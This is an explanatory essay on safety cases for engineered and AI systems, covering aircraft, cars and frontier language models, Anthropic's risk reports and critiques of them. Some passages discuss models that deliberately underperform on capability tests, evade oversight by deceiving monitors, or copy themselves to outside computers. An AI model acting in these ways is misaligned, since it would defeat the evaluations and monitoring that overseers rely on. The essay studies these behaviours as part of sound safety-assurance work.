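Safety cases are often drawn as diagrams. In Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation, a broad claim at the top branches into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) works similarly but has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications.

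*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and needs a further claim that the parts cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to check, such as replacing "safe on the taxiway" with "safe in the simulator", and needs a further claim that the two are similar enough.

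For the taxiing aircraft with its trained network and monitor, the safety case's top claim is that it leaves the pavement no more than once in 10 million hours on dry taxiways in daylight.

| Step in the case | Support | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 million hours is safe enough | Comparison with other risks on the ground | Judgement |
| The network steers dangerously at most once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours without a dangerous error | Tests |
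| The test conditions match those in service | Review of the data and the taxiways | Judgement |
| If the monitor brakes in time, the aircraft stops on the pavement | Calculation from speed, angle and braking force | Proof |
| The brakes deliver that force | Brake trials | Tests |
| The monitor fails in at most 1 in 10,000 emergencies | 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure | Tests |
| The network and the monitor fail independently | Separate sensors and a search for shared causes | Judgement |
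| The combined rate is at most once in 10 million hours | Multiplication | Proof |

The proofs hold only if the claims they rely on are true. If shared causes made the monitor fail in 1 in 100 of the emergencies the network actually causes, the aircraft would leave the pavement once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times the allowed rate. The judgement about independence would be wrong, even though every calculation was valid and every test result accurate.

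### Cases for cars and their networks

UL 4600, a standard that the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020, applies this approach to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Developers must write a safety case, address long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and have an independent assessor check the result, but the standard sets no pass mark or required number of test miles. Developers must also choose measurements that would show whether the claims still hold once the vehicles are on the road. For example, if a case claims that the car rarely fails to detect a cyclist, the developer must keep counting those failures after launch.

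*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, gives a method for assuring the learned component itself. Its six stages cover the component's role in the larger system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and comes with an argument template, so that engineers build the safety case while developing the network.

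*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies all six stages of AMLAS to a network that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of evidence, and the SMIRK team published the complete case for others to reuse. The project shows that engineers can complete such a case, but because the car ran only in a simulator and in a narrow set of conditions, it does not show that the case would predict safety on a road.

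### Arguing that a model can't do harm

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer could make for the safety of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). The inability argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm in question even without safeguards. The control argument is that it couldn't do so with the existing safeguards in place. The trustworthiness argument is that it could cause the harm but reliably wouldn't. The deference argument relies on the verdict of AI advisers that the developer has reason to trust.

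The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic that year, and some of its staff worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI on Goemans and colleagues' template. The template sets out an inability argument about hacking:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it.
2. It poses no such risk through conventional attacks, and none through new kinds of attack.
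3. For conventional attacks, it can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer makes similar claims about other attackers, methods and targets.
4. It can't reach the apprentice's score on capture-the-flag challenges that test those skills.
5. It stayed below that score in suitable tests, and the testers brought out its full ability.

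The whole branch for conventional attacks depends on the fifth step. Suppose an apprentice scores 40 per cent and the model scores 25. If an attacker with better software could raise the model's score to 45, the fourth claim is false and nothing supports the third. Goemans and colleagues list other ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly, or a government might train the model further on secret data that the testers lack. They suggest outside review of the tasks and a threshold low enough to leave a margin. They also considered it very unlikely that models of the time could deliberately underperform, but OpenAI's later findings make that assumption much harder to defend.

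No test supports the branch for new kinds of attack, since nobody can list attacks that don't exist yet. The developer instead promises to watch for them, revise the case and withdraw the model in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives no argument connecting this evidence to the claim of no risk. They are right, because good monitoring could show that the developer would notice a new attack, but not that the model couldn't help with one.

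An inability argument also fails once models improve enough. Anthropic could no longer rely on one for known biological weapons once it decided to treat Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help, so it had to argue from its safeguards instead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability case only as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sound even for near-term systems.

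### What laboratories have published

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest that a leading developer has come to a public safety case. The trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk of the company's models autonomously contributing to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report alongside an internal review and a review by METR. The first regular report followed in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that report's claim of very low risk from AI that automates research.

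The August 2026 report has a more explicit structure. Anthropic bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, most of them about one formula. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is the probability that it exists, times the harm expected if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight unnoticed.

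If that claim is false, several others fail with it. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of having a dangerous hidden tendency, and monitoring would prevent 90 per cent of the resulting harm. The remaining risk equals a 0.2 per cent chance of the full harm. But if the tendency stayed hidden because the model can deceive its monitors, monitoring might prevent almost none of the harm, and the risk would be close to 2 per cent. Mowshowitz makes this objection in *Anthropic Risk Report* to Anthropic's claim that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from a widespread fault it had failed to detect.

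Mowshowitz also disputes that Anthropic has considered enough threats. The company lists eight ways that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as copying itself to outside computers, and argues that each is unlikely or that its safeguards would limit the harm. Mowshowitz replies that this is weak evidence about other threats unless the eight resemble a held-out test set. If the company designed its defences with these eight in mind, its success against them is like a network's score on its own training data. This is a good objection, and Anthropic could not answer it just by adding another threat to the list.

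The August report also covers "Model 2", which is more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A safety case that covered only public releases would have left it out.

Outside reviewers had very different levels of access to the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company also shared extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's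 early-warning threshold. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer accept the conclusion and still dispute a particular step.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers do not give companies that build products on these models a safety case for the model as a component. A hospital that adds a language model to its records system therefore has to argue that the whole system is safe without having a safety case for the model, which is the system's least predictable part.

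### Looking for reasons to doubt

People arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, a habit called confirmation bias. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the accident for the government, found that the people preparing the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for thirty years. They missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Engineers call this kind of exercise "paper safety".

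John Rushby, who wrote the 1988 NASA report on assuring AI software, and Robin Bloomfield proposed a remedy in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They recommend that writers of a safety case search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. The argument should be indefeasible, meaning it has been examined so thoroughly that no new information is likely to overturn it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that most steps should also be deductive, so that if the narrower claims are true, the broader one must be. The remaining doubt is then mainly about the evidence, which people can examine directly.

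Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing evidence by how much it confirms a claim. One measure, which the statistician I. J. Good promoted, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose a model that can't hack has a 95 per cent chance of a low score on a hacking test. If the test is hasty, a capable model might also score low half the time, so a low score raises the probability that the model can't hack from 50 per cent to only about 66 per cent. If thorough elicitation cuts the capable model's chance of a low score to 5 per cent, the same result raises that probability from 50 to 95 per cent.

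They also want confidence to depend more on the system around the AI component than on the component itself. In their later work, as Goemans and colleagues describe it, simpler systems should oversee and safeguard the AI's functions. This works well for the taxiing aircraft, but less well for a general-purpose language model, because its monitor is usually another trained network.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, doubts that AI developers should write safety cases. He says safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about hazards throughout a system's life. They think much of the work on AI safety cases is open to his criticism because it starts too late, with tests of a finished model. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout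 development, and test flights provide only part of the evidence. For a language model, similar decisions could include what information about weapons to leave out of the training data.

### How confident, and is anyone safer?

Most safety cases for AI don't say how likely the top claim is to be true. That probability is hard to estimate. If a conclusion needs six claims, and engineers are 95 per cent sure of each, the doubts could add up to 30 per cent, leaving 70 per cent confidence in the conclusion. For claims that rest on judgement, even the 95 per cent would be a guess.

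One alternative is to count defeaters, which are doubts about the assurance case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score of "19|20" for a case whose writers have resolved 19 of the 20 doubts they identified. The score isn't a probability. It can mislead because the last doubt may be fatal, and because anybody can improve the score by adding trivial doubts and resolving them.

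Goemans and colleagues defend leaving numbers out because a numerical risk threshold would suggest a precision that AI evaluations don't have. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses Assurance 2.0 to try to compare how much confidence different frontier AI safety cases deserve, even if nobody can calculate an absolute probability. Such a comparison would help a developer choose between two sets of safeguards, but not decide whether the better one is good enough.

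There are also few studies of whether safety cases make anything safer. Any improvement after the offshore regulations would be hard to credit to safety cases alone, because Cullen's other recommendations covered design, emergency planning and the involvement of the workforce. Supporters point instead to the long use of safety cases in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues warn that AI developers can use this argument only if they also adopt those industries' methods, from the first analysis of hazards to the system's retirement.
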